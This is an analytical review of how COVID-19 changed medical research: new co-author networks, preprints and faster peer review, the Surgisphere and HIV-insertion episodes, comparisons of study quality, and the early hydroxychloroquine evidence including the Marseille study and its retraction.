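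A paper can have a high fraction of new pairs even if every author has worked with at least one of the others before. Suppose two virologists who often publish together join three doctors from one hospital who have also published together. The five authors make ten pairs. The virologists account for one old pair and the doctors for three, so the other six are new and the paper is 60% "first-time collaboration". Papers like this may have been common. *COVID-19 as a Research Dynamic Transformer* describes newcomers who at first formed a network separate from the established virus researchers, with partners in fields such as urology, clinical trials and public policy.

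Liu and colleagues used the same kind of ratio and found a much smaller effect. After a country's first case, the share of first-time pairs rose by only 0.7 percentage points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The increase appeared in the month of the first case and lasted two more months. Part of the gap between 0.7 points and 40% arises because Gao and colleagues report a relative change. The study design also contributes, because Liu and colleagues compared countries within the same month, so their estimate leaves out anything that encouraged new partnerships everywhere at once. It is hard to tell whether the effect really faded after two months, since by then hardly any countries without a case were left for comparison.

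Having new co-authors did not remove the pivot penalty, as Hill and colleagues found, so the new partnerships were no cure for inexperience.

### Work that needed many hands

Small local teams suited work that a few people could finish with the resources they already had, such as a report on one hospital's first patients. They could not run a trial that needed thousands of patients within weeks, or track a virus that was changing in many countries at once. Scientists needed large groups for those tasks and found ways to coordinate them with less effort.

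A large trial coordinates its hospitals through a common protocol. If a hundred hospitals had to agree with one another on every detail, there would be 4,950 pairs to reconcile, compared with only a hundred links if each hospital follows instructions from one centre.

Sharing a genome takes even less coordination. *Collaborating in the Time of COVID-19* recounts that scientists posted the first sequence of the virus on Virological, a website for data not yet published. Laboratories worldwide could then use it without forming a team. The article also describes a graphic designer who worked with a nurse and an epidemiologist on a poster about breaking the chain of infection. Volunteers translated the poster into ten languages. The three collaborators had to agree on the content, but each translator could then work alone.

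Co-authorship records miss nearly all of this sharing, because using a shared sequence doesn't make someone a co-author of the paper that announced it. A fall in international co-authorship therefore does not by itself mean that scientists were sharing less across borders. Institutions were also better connected than during the SARS outbreak. *Impact of Coronavirus Outbreaks on Science and Society* compares early networks of institutions and finds three fairly well-connected clusters for COVID-19 and nine isolated ones for SARS.

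### Novelty and value

Liu and colleagues tested the common assumption that new partners bring new ideas. Their novelty score is the share of a paper's entity pairs that the language model places further apart than 90% of the pairs in the whole collection of coronavirus papers. A paper with four entities has six pairs, so it scores 0.33 if two of them are that far apart.

Coronavirus papers with more first-time pairs of authors scored lower on novelty before the pandemic but higher during it. International papers had also scored lower, and that gap closed. The earlier pattern extended beyond coronavirus research. Shin, Kim and Kogler (2022), in *Scientific collaboration, research funding, and novelty in scientific knowledge*, found that collaboration went with lower novelty in European papers from 2008 to 2017. Liu and colleagues think that urgency made people work harder to overcome the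 awkwardness of a new partnership. Another explanation is that newcomers from distant fields brought both unfamiliar co-authors and unfamiliar entities, so the two rose together without one causing the other.

The score measures how far apart two things are in the model's representation of biomedical language, but not how many papers have already paired them. If five hundred teams test the same unlikely drug against COVID-19, the last paper can score as high as the first. A field can therefore look more novel even as its researchers converge on one idea. Liu and colleagues got broadly the same results with an older measure of novelty, which makes it less likely that the rise is a quirk of the language model.

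Novelty scores don't measure whether a paper is right or useful. A false claim linking an obscure gene to the disease scores as high as a true one. A careful trial of a common steroid in patients with severe pneumonia might score close to zero, even if its result could change treatment in every hospital.

Citations don't directly measure usefulness, but they show which papers other scientists noticed. *One-year in* found that a COVID-19 paper with twice as many authors as another from the same journal and month tended to draw about 57% more citations. International papers drew about a fifth more than domestic ones with equally large teams, although American papers showed no clear advantage. Large teams may have done better work, but they also have more colleagues to hear about the paper and cite it.

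## Preprints and faster peer review

Journals published 93% of the studies about the 2003 SARS outbreak after it had ended, according to *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19*. A life-science manuscript usually takes about six months to go from submission to acceptance, which is longer than some epidemics last. In 2020 many researchers avoided the wait by posting preprints, and journals shortened it by reviewing pandemic papers faster. This got good results to doctors sooner, but it also exposed the public to errors sooner.

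### From manuscript to headline

The main preprint servers for biology and medicine are bioRxiv and medRxiv. Their staff take one to three days to screen a manuscript for problems such as plagiarism or a danger to public health, but they do not judge whether its findings are right.

*The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 19,000 COVID-19 publications by the end of April 2020, of which about 35% were preprints. By the end of October there were more than 125,000 publications, and about 25% were preprints. Preprints had played almost no part in earlier epidemics. Researchers posted 78 on Zika and 10 on Ebola to bioRxiv during those outbreaks, compared with 10,232 on COVID-19 to bioRxiv and medRxiv in ten months. Of the corresponding authors on the COVID-19 preprints, 85% had never posted to either server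 before.

Fraser and colleagues also compared the attention that COVID-19 preprints and other preprints on these servers received between January and October 2020:

| Share of preprints with at least one | COVID-19 | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | 57.9% | 21.5% |
| News article | 28.7% | 1.0% |
| Blog post | 14.3% | 9.1% |
| Comment on the server | 15.9% | 3.1% |

The public and scientists were often interested in different preprints. Only one preprint in the top ten on Twitter, in the news or on blogs was also among the ten most cited. The most tweeted preprint, a survey of antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, appeared in 434 news articles. From mid-March both servers carried a banner warning journalists not to report preprints as established information. Of 81 COVID-19 policy documents from WHO, the European disease control agency and the British parliament's science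 office, 52 cited at least one preprint.

### How journals saved time

In *Pandemic Publishing*, Horbach (2020) studied how quickly 14 medical journals published papers. According to the summary of his work in *Ivermectin repurposing for COVID-19*, the time from submission to publication fell by an average of 49%, but only for papers about COVID-19. An early analysis of 14 journals, cited in *Monitoring Information Flow on Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, found a drop of 57 days, from 117 to 60. Most of the reduction came from peer review. Fraser and colleagues cite figures for 14 journals in which the review stage became 45 days shorter and the editing stage 14 days shorter.

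Journals saved some of this time by asking less of authors. Horbach said in Voxweb's *a corona publication appears twice as fast* that some journals had stopped letting reviewers request extra experiments, partly because many laboratories were closed. Such experiments usually take a few months. Skipping them gets sound papers to readers sooner but also lets through papers that needed the extra evidence.

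Journals accepted some papers so quickly that it is hard to see how anyone could have reviewed them properly. Besançon, Peiffer-Smadja and colleagues (2021), in *Open science saves lives*, found submission and acceptance dates for 8,455 COVID-19 articles. Journals had accepted 699 of them on the day of submission or the day after, and 297 of those had at least one author who was an editor or board member of the same journal. Most of the 699 were editorials, letters or reviews, which often need little outside checking. But roughly 220 reported original research, and 71 of those had an author on the journal's editorial board. Favouritism may explain some of these acceptances, but editors also know which papers their journal wants. Readers could not tell which explanation applied because journals rarely published the reviewers' reports.

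Peer review of COVID-19 papers sped up most at the start of the pandemic. *Covid-19 refereeing duration and impact in major medical journals* found that journals reviewed these papers 1.9 to 3.4 times as fast as other papers in the first five months of 2020, and 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast over the whole year. *COVID-19-Related manuscripts* reports that after two years the median gap between a COVID-19 preprint and its journal article was 178 days. The typical gap for bioRxiv preprints before the pandemic was slightly shorter, at 166 days.

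### What changed before publication

If peer review corrects many serious errors, conclusions should often change between preprint and journal publication. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with those of their published versions. Four annotators marked each difference in meaning, because software that measures changes in wording often gave harmless rearrangements a high score. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of the others, though only one article contradicted its preprint.

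The percentages correspond to about 15 COVID-19 papers and 7 others, so the difference between the groups is uncertain. The COVID-19 papers were also unusual because they had reached a journal by the end of April 2020, after a median of 19 days, when only 4% of COVID-19 preprints had done so. Preprints that journals rejected or sent back for major revisions would mostly be missing from the sample.

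Later studies of clinical trials had more time to follow each preprint. *Consistency of covid-19 trial preprints with published reports* (2022), by Zeraatkar and colleagues, found no important disagreement between the preprint and published versions of 74 trials, according to *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, examined 119 pairs in more detail. The outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions differed in 55% of them, but the numbers usually changed very little. The conclusion about whether the treatment worked changed in only two trials. One went from no benefit to benefit after the researchers changed their statistical method. In the other, the researchers found errors in their analysis, withdrew the preprint and then published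 a negative result.

These comparisons leave out preprints that never reached a journal. *Evaluation of Publication of COVID-19–Related Articles Initially Presented as Preprints* found that slightly more than half of the COVID-19 preprints posted on medRxiv in 2020 had reached a journal by October 2022, and that the share had barely grown in the previous seven months. Some of the others may be sound work that authors abandoned once the question became less urgent. But Bai and colleagues found that trials at low risk of bias reached journals at about three times the rate of trials at high risk, so the omitted preprints are probably worse on average.

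Suppose 12 of 100 preprints reach a wrong conclusion, and journals publish 58, including two of the wrong ones. Even if peer review corrects both, comparing the published articles with their preprints would show a changed conclusion in only 3% of pairs, although 12% of the original preprints were wrong. The comparison also misses any error that survives peer review, because the preprint and the article then agree. For example, a study based on invented patients would appear consistent if both versions used the same fabricated data.

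### A preprint withdrawn within three days

On 31 January 2020, researchers in India posted a preprint on bioRxiv about the new virus's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. They reported four short insertions that resembled parts of HIV, and thought the resemblance was unlikely to be a coincidence. Many readers took this as a hint that someone had built the virus in a laboratory.

Scientists quickly pointed out that the matches with HIV were too short to mean much, with some only six amino acids long. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible sequences of six. But public databases contain billions of amino acids, so a given sequence of six will usually appear many times by chance. Anyone could search those databases and find the same short sequences in organisms unrelated to HIV.

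The authors withdrew the preprint within three days. By December, Fraser and colleagues had counted 129 comments on the server, 102 news articles and 16,608 tweets, which made it the fourth most tweeted COVID-19 preprint on the two servers. The totals do not show how many tweets came after the withdrawal, but withdrawing the preprint could not remove the earlier ones.

### The Surgisphere papers

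Surgisphere was an American company that claimed to hold the electronic records of COVID-19 patients from hospitals around the world. In April 2020 its owner, Sapan Desai, and his co-authors used the records in a preprint about ivermectin, a drug against parasites. They reported that 0.7% of patients who received the drug had died, compared with 18.6% of those who did not receive it. In a revised version, which compared patients with similar characteristics, the figures were 1.4% and 8.5%.

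*Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* (O'Mathúna, 2022) describes how Carlos Chaccour, a Venezuelan doctor who had studied ivermectin in Africa, saw that Surgisphere's figures could not be right. The data included three African patients on ventilators at a time when Africa had only two known cases, neither on a ventilator. Chaccour also doubted that many African hospitals had the electronic records that Surgisphere claimed to collect.

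In May the same database supplied the data for two papers in leading medical journals. The first, in The New England Journal of Medicine, covered almost 9,000 patients and concluded that those with heart disease fared worse. Other doctors had reported the same thing, so the paper attracted little suspicion. The second appeared in The Lancet on 22 May. According to Lee, Rayner and colleagues (2020) in *The Rise and Fall of Hydroxychloroquine*, the study covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals and linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths and dangerous heart rhythms.

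WHO stopped giving hydroxychloroquine to new patients in its Solidarity trial the next day, according to O'Mathúna. The French research institute INSERM did the same in the DisCoVeRy trial. COPCOV, a trial meant to test whether the drug could protect 40,000 health workers from infection, also went on hold. These were reasonable precautions if the data were real.

Both papers had passed peer review, and readers again found the problems. The figures for Australia exceeded the official count, which The Lancet at first treated as an error to correct. Journalists then called Australian hospitals and found none that had heard of Surgisphere. They also learned that the company had published medical textbooks before 2019, and that its data recorded patients' race in countries where hospitals do not collect it. Surgisphere refused to let independent auditors see the records, citing confidentiality.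 Desai's co-authors admitted that they had not seen the data either.

Both journals retracted their papers on 4 June 2020, 13 days after the Lancet paper appeared and almost five weeks after the other. Some of the co-authors took down the ivermectin preprint, saying it had not been ready for peer review. The interrupted trials restarted, but Lee and colleagues report that some of the largest planned trials of hydroxychloroquine lost their funding or ethics approval after the scare. Later results showed no benefit in hospital patients, so the pause probably did not keep anyone from a cure, but it delayed the evidence doctors needed to stop using the drug.

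### Which errors readers could check

Readers exposed the HIV claim in three days and the Lancet paper in 13, a difference too small to show that preprints are safer than journals. A competent reviewer would probably have rejected the HIV preprint, though perhaps not within three days. The Surgisphere papers are stronger evidence against relying on peer review, because reviewers at two of the world's most selective journals missed problems that outsiders found within weeks.

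Access to the data probably explains much of the difference in speed. The HIV claim rested on public sequences, which a biologist could check in an afternoon. The hospital records were private, so outsiders had to look for contradictions with official statistics and call hospitals. Besançon and colleagues recommend that journals require authors to share their data, or let a trusted third party inspect them if privacy prevents sharing. Such an inspection would have caught Surgisphere before publication without requiring reviewers to investigate.

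Open scrutiny also depends on someone taking an interest. About 84% of COVID-19 preprints received no comments on the servers, though some critics wrote on Twitter or elsewhere. Even the much-discussed Elgazzar preprint, which reported a suspect trial of ivermectin, stayed up for eight months.

### Results that could not wait

The strongest case for preprints comes from large trials that produced clear answers. Bai and colleagues note that doctors adopted dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, after the RECOVERY trial posted its results but before a journal published them. Negative results can be urgent too. RECOVERY posted its findings on hydroxychloroquine in July 2020, and Solidarity posted interim results for several repurposed antiviral drugs in October, so doctors didn't have to wait for a journal to learn that these treatments did little.

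Among the 2021 trials that Bai and colleagues followed, the median wait between preprint and article was 186 days. Zeraatkar and colleagues conclude that people who summarise evidence should consider preprints, since many trials have no other source for several months. But anyone using them has to keep checking for new versions. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* warns that the reported evidence often shifts between versions, so a summary can go out of date even without a new trial.

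### Why retraction counts mislead

Besançon and colleagues found 29 COVID-19 papers and preprints that the website Retraction Watch had listed in 2020 as retracted or under a formal expression of concern. They estimated that more than 80,000 COVID-19 papers and preprints existed by then, so the rate was roughly 4 per 10,000. They compare this with a review of journals that assess statistics, where the retraction rate was 5 to 7 per 10,000. The COVID-19 rate is lower, but the papers were less than a year old and many retractions take longer than that.

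A larger total of retractions in a later year would not necessarily mean that the research was worse, because retractions accumulate as papers age and more people look for mistakes in famous papers. The reasons for retraction also vary. Eight of the 29 cases involved the study design or data analysis, and in two of those the authors had asked for the retraction so they could do further analysis. Four others involved suspected fabrication or falsification.

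Retraction counts miss many bad papers. One journal left a hydroxychloroquine study in print after reviewers it had commissioned found major flaws, on the grounds that the paper allowed scientific debate. Researchers can also replace a mistaken preprint with a new version without retracting it. The rate was much higher when Bai and colleagues followed a defined group of preprints, in which 2 of 152 trials were withdrawn because of errors in the analysis. That rate is very imprecise because it is based on only two cases, but its denominator is clear.

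### Preprints after the emergency

Journals remained the main route for medical research even as preprints drew attention. Only about 2–7% of COVID-19 journal articles from 2020 to 2023 had an earlier preprint, according to *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC*. The true share may be higher, since databases can miss the link between a preprint and its journal article when the title changes. Researchers posted preprints again when mpox spread in 2022. In *An evaluation of the preprints*, Sterian, Samra and colleagues (2024) identified 76 from the first four months of the outbreak that they could follow to publication.

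Preprints have since gained firmer institutional support. Since January 2025, the Gates Foundation, a major funder of global health research, has required grantees to post their manuscripts as preprints. In March 2025, a new non-profit, openRxiv, took over bioRxiv and medRxiv from the laboratory that had founded bioRxiv. These changes make it easier for researchers to post preprints, but they do not show how often doctors rely on them when treating patients.

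## Whether COVID-19 studies were worse than ordinary ones

Grading COVID-19 papers and ordinary papers by the same criteria is a better test of whether the surge produced poor research than counting retractions, which can't answer the question. The ordinary papers are needed for comparison because medical research already had plenty of faults before 2020. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* used a machine-learning tool to grade trials published between 1966 and 2018. Some were at risk of bias because recruiters might have known which treatment the next patient would get. The share of trials with this problem fell over time, but only from 63% to 51%.

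People who call COVID-19 research poor may mean that the average study was worse than usual, that researchers relied on weaker kinds of study, or that even the best studies were bad. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

### Comparisons from the first wave

Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Following the science?*, graded 165 research papers, 54 of them on COVID-19, that four leading medical journals published between February and mid-May 2020. They judged 33% of the COVID-19 papers to be at low risk of bias, compared with 73% of the others. The COVID-19 studies were also smaller, with a median of 96 participants against 815, and typically followed patients for four weeks instead of a year. The journals had already retracted or substantially corrected seven of the COVID-19 papers, but none of the others.

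Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, looked at a much wider range of journals. They found 686 clinical papers on COVID-19 by 14 May 2020. For 539 of these, they could find a paper with the same study design that the same journal had published about a year earlier. Pairs of reviewers scored both papers using a standard checklist for that design:

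| Study design | Pairs | COVID-19 papers | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case series (average score out of 5) | 277 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies (average score out of 8) | 174 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case-control studies (average score out of 8) | 32 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Diagnostic studies (share at low risk of bias) | 53 | 23% | 45% |

A case series describes a group of patients, usually without a comparison group. A cohort study follows people over time, and a case-control study compares people who have a condition with people who don't. Jung and colleagues found three pairs of randomised trials, too few to compare.

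Journals accepted the COVID-19 papers after a median of 13 days, compared with 110 days for the earlier ones. Among the COVID-19 case series and cohort studies, those accepted fastest also scored lower. Hasty review may have let weak papers through, but less selective journals may also be quicker.

### A change in the mix of studies

An average can fall even if no kind of study gets worse. Suppose that case series always score 3 and trials always score 8, and that the share of case series rises from 20% to 60%:

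| | Case series | Trials | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% × 3 | 80% × 8 | 7 |
| During | 60% × 3 | 40% × 8 | 5 |

The average drops by two points, although every trial and every case series is as good as before.

The actual mix of study types changed even more than this. In *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications*, Zdravkovic, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2020) examined original research published in three top medical journals from mid-March to mid-April 2020. Only one of the 13 COVID-19 articles was a randomised trial, compared with 38 of the 52 others. That was partly unavoidable, since doctors had to describe the disease before they could test treatments for it, and trials take time.

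The COVID-19 articles averaged 12.6 points on a 28-point checklist, or 45% of the maximum, and the others averaged 23.7, or 85%. But some criteria did not apply to every article. A case series, for example, can't earn points for randomising its patients. When Zdravkovic and colleagues left out the criteria that did not apply, the averages were 72% and 91%. The gap shrank from 40 percentage points to 19, so about half of it came from criteria that did not fit the type of study.

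The mix of study types explains less of the difference in risk of bias that Quinn and colleagues found. Randomised trials made up 11% of their COVID-19 papers and 53% of the others. Among the papers on other subjects, 77% of trials and 61% of observational studies were at low risk of bias, or 71% of the two types combined. The COVID-19 papers included six trials and 46 observational studies. At the same rates, about 33 of these 52 (63%) would have been at low risk, but only 16 (31%) were. The mix therefore accounts for about 8 of the 40 percentage points between 71% and 31%, and the rest is a difference between COVID-19 papers and other papers of the same type.

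"Observational" is a broad category, and the COVID-19 papers in it may have included more of the weaker designs. In a finer breakdown, the mix of designs could therefore explain more of the gap in quality. But Jung and colleagues still found a gap when they compared case series only with case series and cohort studies only with cohort studies.

Quinn and colleagues also checked how fully each paper described its methods and results. On average, the COVID-19 papers reported 72% of the items that guidelines call for, compared with 84% for the others. Much of this gap did come from the mix of study types. The figures were 87% and 90% among trials, and 69% and 75% among observational studies. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

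### Points lost because the disease was new

Some of the low scores reflect how new the disease was. In the comparison by Jung and colleagues, the reviewers thought that 57% of COVID-19 case series had followed patients for long enough, compared with 97% of the earlier ones. That item accounts for 0.4 of the one-point gap between the two groups of case series, and for a little under 0.4 of the 1.3-point gap among cohort studies. Nobody writing in April 2020 could have followed COVID-19 patients for a year, so a short study is not evidence of carelessness, though it still leaves the reader not knowing what happened to the patients later.

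Other lost points are harder to excuse. Only 42% of the COVID-19 case series met the standard for how they selected patients, compared with 62% of the earlier ones, and researchers can explain which patients they included even in a hurry.

Reviewers also had to use their judgement, and they could see which papers were about COVID-19. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may have marked those papers down, perhaps without realising it.

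A later study shows how much checklist scores can vary. Alsawaf, Firwana and colleagues (2025), in *The Methodological Quality of Case Series Published Early vs. Late*, used the same checklist for case series as Jung and colleagues. They compared 81 reports from 2020 with 158 later ones on long COVID, the symptoms that persist after an infection. They expected the early reports to be worse but found little difference. In their data, 91% of the early reports had followed patients for long enough, compared with 57% in Jung and colleagues' study. The early reports came from six reviews, which may have included better ones, but the two teams probably also differed on what counts as long enough. A difference between two groups graded by the same team is therefore more informative than either group's score.

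### Trials that may have been no worse

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* (Smith, DeVito and colleagues, 2023). It is a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers analysed their data. This makes it difficult to pick measures afterwards that give a striking result.

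Smith and colleagues committed to four measures of a drug trial's design. They checked whether it had a control group, was randomised, was blinded, and had been registered before it began. They counted a trial as blinded if at least one party, such as the patients or the people assessing them, did not know who received which treatment.

They also chose two comparison groups in advance. The main one was a random sample of drug trials for any other condition, registered in 2019. The second contained trials from 2016 to 2019 for conditions that resemble COVID-19 in some way, such as pneumonia, influenza and respiratory failure. Each group had between 818 and 844 trials:

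| Share of trials | COVID-19 | Any other condition, 2019 | Similar conditions, 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a control group | 87% | 75% | 88% |
| Randomised | 82% | 70% | 83% |
| Blinded | 45% | 46% | 61% |
| Registered before starting | 68% | 74% | 67% |

COVID-19 trials used control groups and randomisation more often than trials in the general sample, and about as often as trials for similar conditions. They used blinding less often than trials for similar conditions.

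The results became less clear once Smith and colleagues adjusted for the trial's phase, size, region, sponsor and other features. The odds that a COVID-19 trial had a control group were 1.86 times those in the general sample, but only 0.45 times those in trials for similar conditions. The odds of randomisation were also higher than in the general sample and lower than in trials for similar conditions. Blinding was less common in COVID-19 trials in both adjusted comparisons, and there was no clear difference in advance registration. Smith and colleagues call their findings "inconclusive", but say that pandemic trials may have been designed no worse than usual, and possibly better on some measures.

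Vaccines may have contributed to the reversal. They were tested in 29% of the trials for similar conditions but only 6% of the COVID-19 trials. If vaccine trials are more likely to have control groups and blinding, they would have set an unusually high standard for the COVID-19 trials, which mostly tested treatments. Smith and colleagues had planned to adjust for the type of treatment but left it out of this comparison because the statistical model did not run properly with that variable. They did adjust for whether a trial aimed to prevent or treat disease, which should have removed part of the problem.

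Registrations also show only what researchers planned. A team can register a randomised, blinded trial and then run it badly, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that haste may have made departures from the plan more common. Many of the trials were also small, so even the well-designed ones may not have given useful answers.

### Which differences to adjust for

Smith and colleagues criticise Jung and colleagues for not adjusting for other differences between the COVID-19 papers and the earlier ones. Their main example is trial phase. Early-phase trials mostly test safety and dose, often with few patients and no control group. If a new disease has more of them, its trials could score lower on average even if the researchers were just as careful.

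That example has little bearing on the scores that Jung and colleagues compared, because they excluded trials, and only trials have phases. The COVID-19 trials in the registered report also weren't unusually early compared with trials in general. About 46% were in phase 1 or 2, compared with 43% of the general sample. They were earlier than trials for similar conditions, of which only 32% were in those phases.

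The broader criticism is fair. In the matched comparison, 70% of the COVID-19 papers came from Asia or Oceania, compared with 31% of the earlier papers. More of the COVID-19 papers also relied on existing records. Either difference could have affected the scores. Quinn and colleagues did adjust for study design, journal, funding, publication date and whether the results were positive, and the gap they found barely changed.

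However, adjusting for study design can hide one of the ways urgency lowered quality, if urgency led researchers to use old hospital records instead of following new patients. Judging whether researchers became careless requires comparing similar studies, but a doctor deciding how far to trust the literature needs the unadjusted difference.

The registered report conflicts with the earlier comparisons less than it seems to. Quinn and colleagues and Jung and colleagues mostly graded observational studies published in the first months of the pandemic, while Smith and colleagues examined plans for drug trials. Researchers could have planned their trials as well as usual while journals published many hasty case series.

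### Writing errors and later studies

Haste doesn't seem to have made researchers worse at reporting their numbers. For another registered report, *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints*, van Aert, Nuijten and colleagues (2023) checked 533 COVID-19 preprints and 533 others for figures that contradict each other, such as "7%" for five patients out of 100. They found such errors in 9.1% of the statistics in COVID-19 preprints and 9.4% in the others. They suggest that researchers may have saved time on designing studies and collecting data, which take longer than writing. Their check can't detect a badly chosen sample of patients, the sort of fault the earlier comparisons found.

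In evidence from later in the pandemic, COVID-19 reviews look similar in quality to other reviews from the same period but worse than older ones. McDermott, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *The quality of COVID-19 systematic reviews during the coronavirus 2019 pandemic*, examined systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. Of the reviews published between March 2020 and September 2022, 10% of those on COVID-19 and 11% of those on other subjects were at low risk of bias. The share was 36% in a sample from 2018.

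The share of reviews at low risk may have fallen because lockdown affected everyone who wrote reviews, whatever their subject. It could also have fallen without any general decline in quality, if the subscription database that graded the reviews had changed which ones it assessed. The database had assessed only about a tenth of the reviews it held, giving priority to some because of the journal or a subscriber's request, and the pandemic sample contained about half as many reviews per month as the 2018 sample.

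COVID-19 trials may have improved in some respects. Smith and colleagues found that blinding and advance registration became more common over time, but saw no clear trend in control groups or randomisation. *The methodological reporting quality in strictly randomized controlled trials for COVID-19* found no significant difference in overall quality between trials that recruited patients during the first wave and later ones. Among trials published in English, 75% of those from the first wave were at high risk of bias because participants knew their treatment, compared with 23% of later ones, but there were only about 13 later trials.

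### The best studies

There is good evidence that the average clinical paper on COVID-19 was weaker than usual in the first wave, and that a change in the mix of study designs was only part of the reason. These comparisons are much weaker evidence about the best studies. Quinn and colleagues rated one of six COVID-19 trials at low risk of bias, and Jung and colleagues also thought poorly of the six they found. But both teams stopped collecting papers in mid-May 2020, before RECOVERY announced its first results in June, so their samples could not include the large trials that later changed how doctors treated the disease.

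Low average quality does less harm if doctors can recognise the good studies and ignore the rest. In the spring of 2020 they had few good studies, and the weak ones got a great deal of attention. By the end of April, the 13 COVID-19 articles that Zdravkovic and colleagues examined had a median of 45 citations, while articles on other subjects from the same weeks had about two. Smith and colleagues point out that some poor trials unduly influenced treatment around the world, and a count of well-designed trials would not capture that influence.

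## Hydroxychloroquine and the crowding of trials onto one drug

One of the weak studies that influenced treatment in the spring of 2020 was a French report on 36 patients, 20 of whom had taken hydroxychloroquine. Less than three months later, a single American registry listed 143 trials of hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine. Most of the evidence that the drug did not help hospital patients came from just two large trials.

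### From cell cultures to a hospital in Marseille

Chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine are old malaria drugs, and doctors also prescribe hydroxychloroquine for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Early in 2020, researchers reported that both drugs acted against the new virus in cell cultures, at concentrations that seemed achievable with safe doses. Researchers in China then claimed in a brief report that chloroquine had helped about 100 patients, but they did not identify the comparison group.

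The laboratory argument compared the wrong concentrations. Both drugs build up inside cells. Suppose a culture fluid with 1 unit of the drug stops the virus, and the cells in the dish soak up 100 units. Lung tissue with 50 units then holds half as much as those cells did, but comparing it with the fluid makes it seem to hold fifty times the necessary dose. The right comparison is between the fluid in the dish and the free drug outside the patient's cells. Pharmacologists at the US drug regulator made that comparison and found that ordinary doses fell well short of the level that stopped the virus in the dish. The agency published this conclusion in June and warned that a large enough dose would be too toxic (FDA 2020).

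By then doctors had been giving the drug to patients for months, partly because of the French study. *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* (Gautret, Lagier and colleagues, 2020) reported the results of offering hydroxychloroquine to patients at an institute in Marseille directed by Didier Raoult, a co-author of the paper. The controls were Marseille patients who refused the drug or could not take it, and patients at other hospitals in southern France. On the sixth day, 14 of the 20 treated patients (70%) tested negative for the virus, compared with 2 of the 16 controls (12.5%). Six of the treated patients had also received azithromycin, an antibiotic, and all six tested negative, though one tested positive again two days later.

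Gautret and colleagues had planned to recruit 48 patients and follow them for 14 days, but they published earlier because they thought the results too important to hold back. They recommended treating COVID-19 patients with both hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin. Besançon and colleagues point out that the reported outcomes also differed from those listed in the European trial register.

### What was wrong with the French study

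The study had started with 26 treated patients, but Gautret and colleagues left six of them out of the results because they had stopped treatment early. Three had gone to intensive care, one had died the day after testing negative, one had left hospital and one had felt sick. If all six counted as still infected, the share testing negative would fall from 70% to 54%, which is still well above the controls. But four of the 26 treated patients died or went to intensive care within days, while none of the 16 controls dropped out. These numbers are far too small to show that the drug did harm, but they also give no sign that it helped patients recover.

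Some of the controls' results were also guesses, since five controls had no test on the sixth day, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and Coronavirus Disease 2019*. A re-analysis cited in that paper left out the missing data and found no difference between the groups on any day, though it included even fewer patients. Leaving out only those five controls still leaves a gap, with 2 of the remaining 11 controls testing negative, compared with 14 of the 20 treated patients.

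More seriously, all the treated patients were in Marseille, while many of the controls were elsewhere. One of the authors, Valérie Giordanengo, later told the journal that she believed the laboratories in Marseille and Nice had used different techniques or interpreted the tests by different rules. If one laboratory calls a faint trace of virus negative and another calls it positive, patients tested at the first will seem to recover faster, whatever drug they take. Randomly assigning patients within each hospital would have prevented this.

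*Statistical review of Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*, by three trial statisticians (Dahly, Gates and Morris, 2020), is dated 23 March, three days after the study it assessed appeared online. The publisher did not announce a retraction until December 2024. By then the study was the most cited retracted COVID-19 study, according to IFLScience.

The retraction statement for *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* is mainly about ethics. The journal could not confirm that the researchers had waited for ethical approval before recruiting patients, and it thought the patients who received azithromycin should have given specific consent. Giordanengo and two other authors no longer wanted their names on the paper. Five authors disputed the retraction.

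### Endorsement and authorisation

President Donald Trump enthusiastically endorsed chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine in mid-March 2020, BuzzFeed reported. He called them a "game changer", according to Law360's *Malaria Meds Don't Cure Virus, May Hinder Gilead Drug* (2020). On 28 March the FDA issued an emergency authorisation that allowed doctors to give the drugs from a national stockpile to hospital patients who could not join a trial.

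To issue such an authorisation, the FDA only has to find it reasonable to believe that a drug may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The agency relied on the laboratory results, the Chinese report and the French study. It also noted that China and Korea had reportedly included the drugs in treatment guidelines, and that experts at several American hospitals were discussing their use. Many doctors were already prescribing them, which made it harder to keep enough in stock for lupus patients and for trials.

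*Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* (Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021) reports that 59% of a group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York City received hydroxychloroquine that spring. Most of these patients could have helped determine whether the drug worked if their doctors had assigned it at random.

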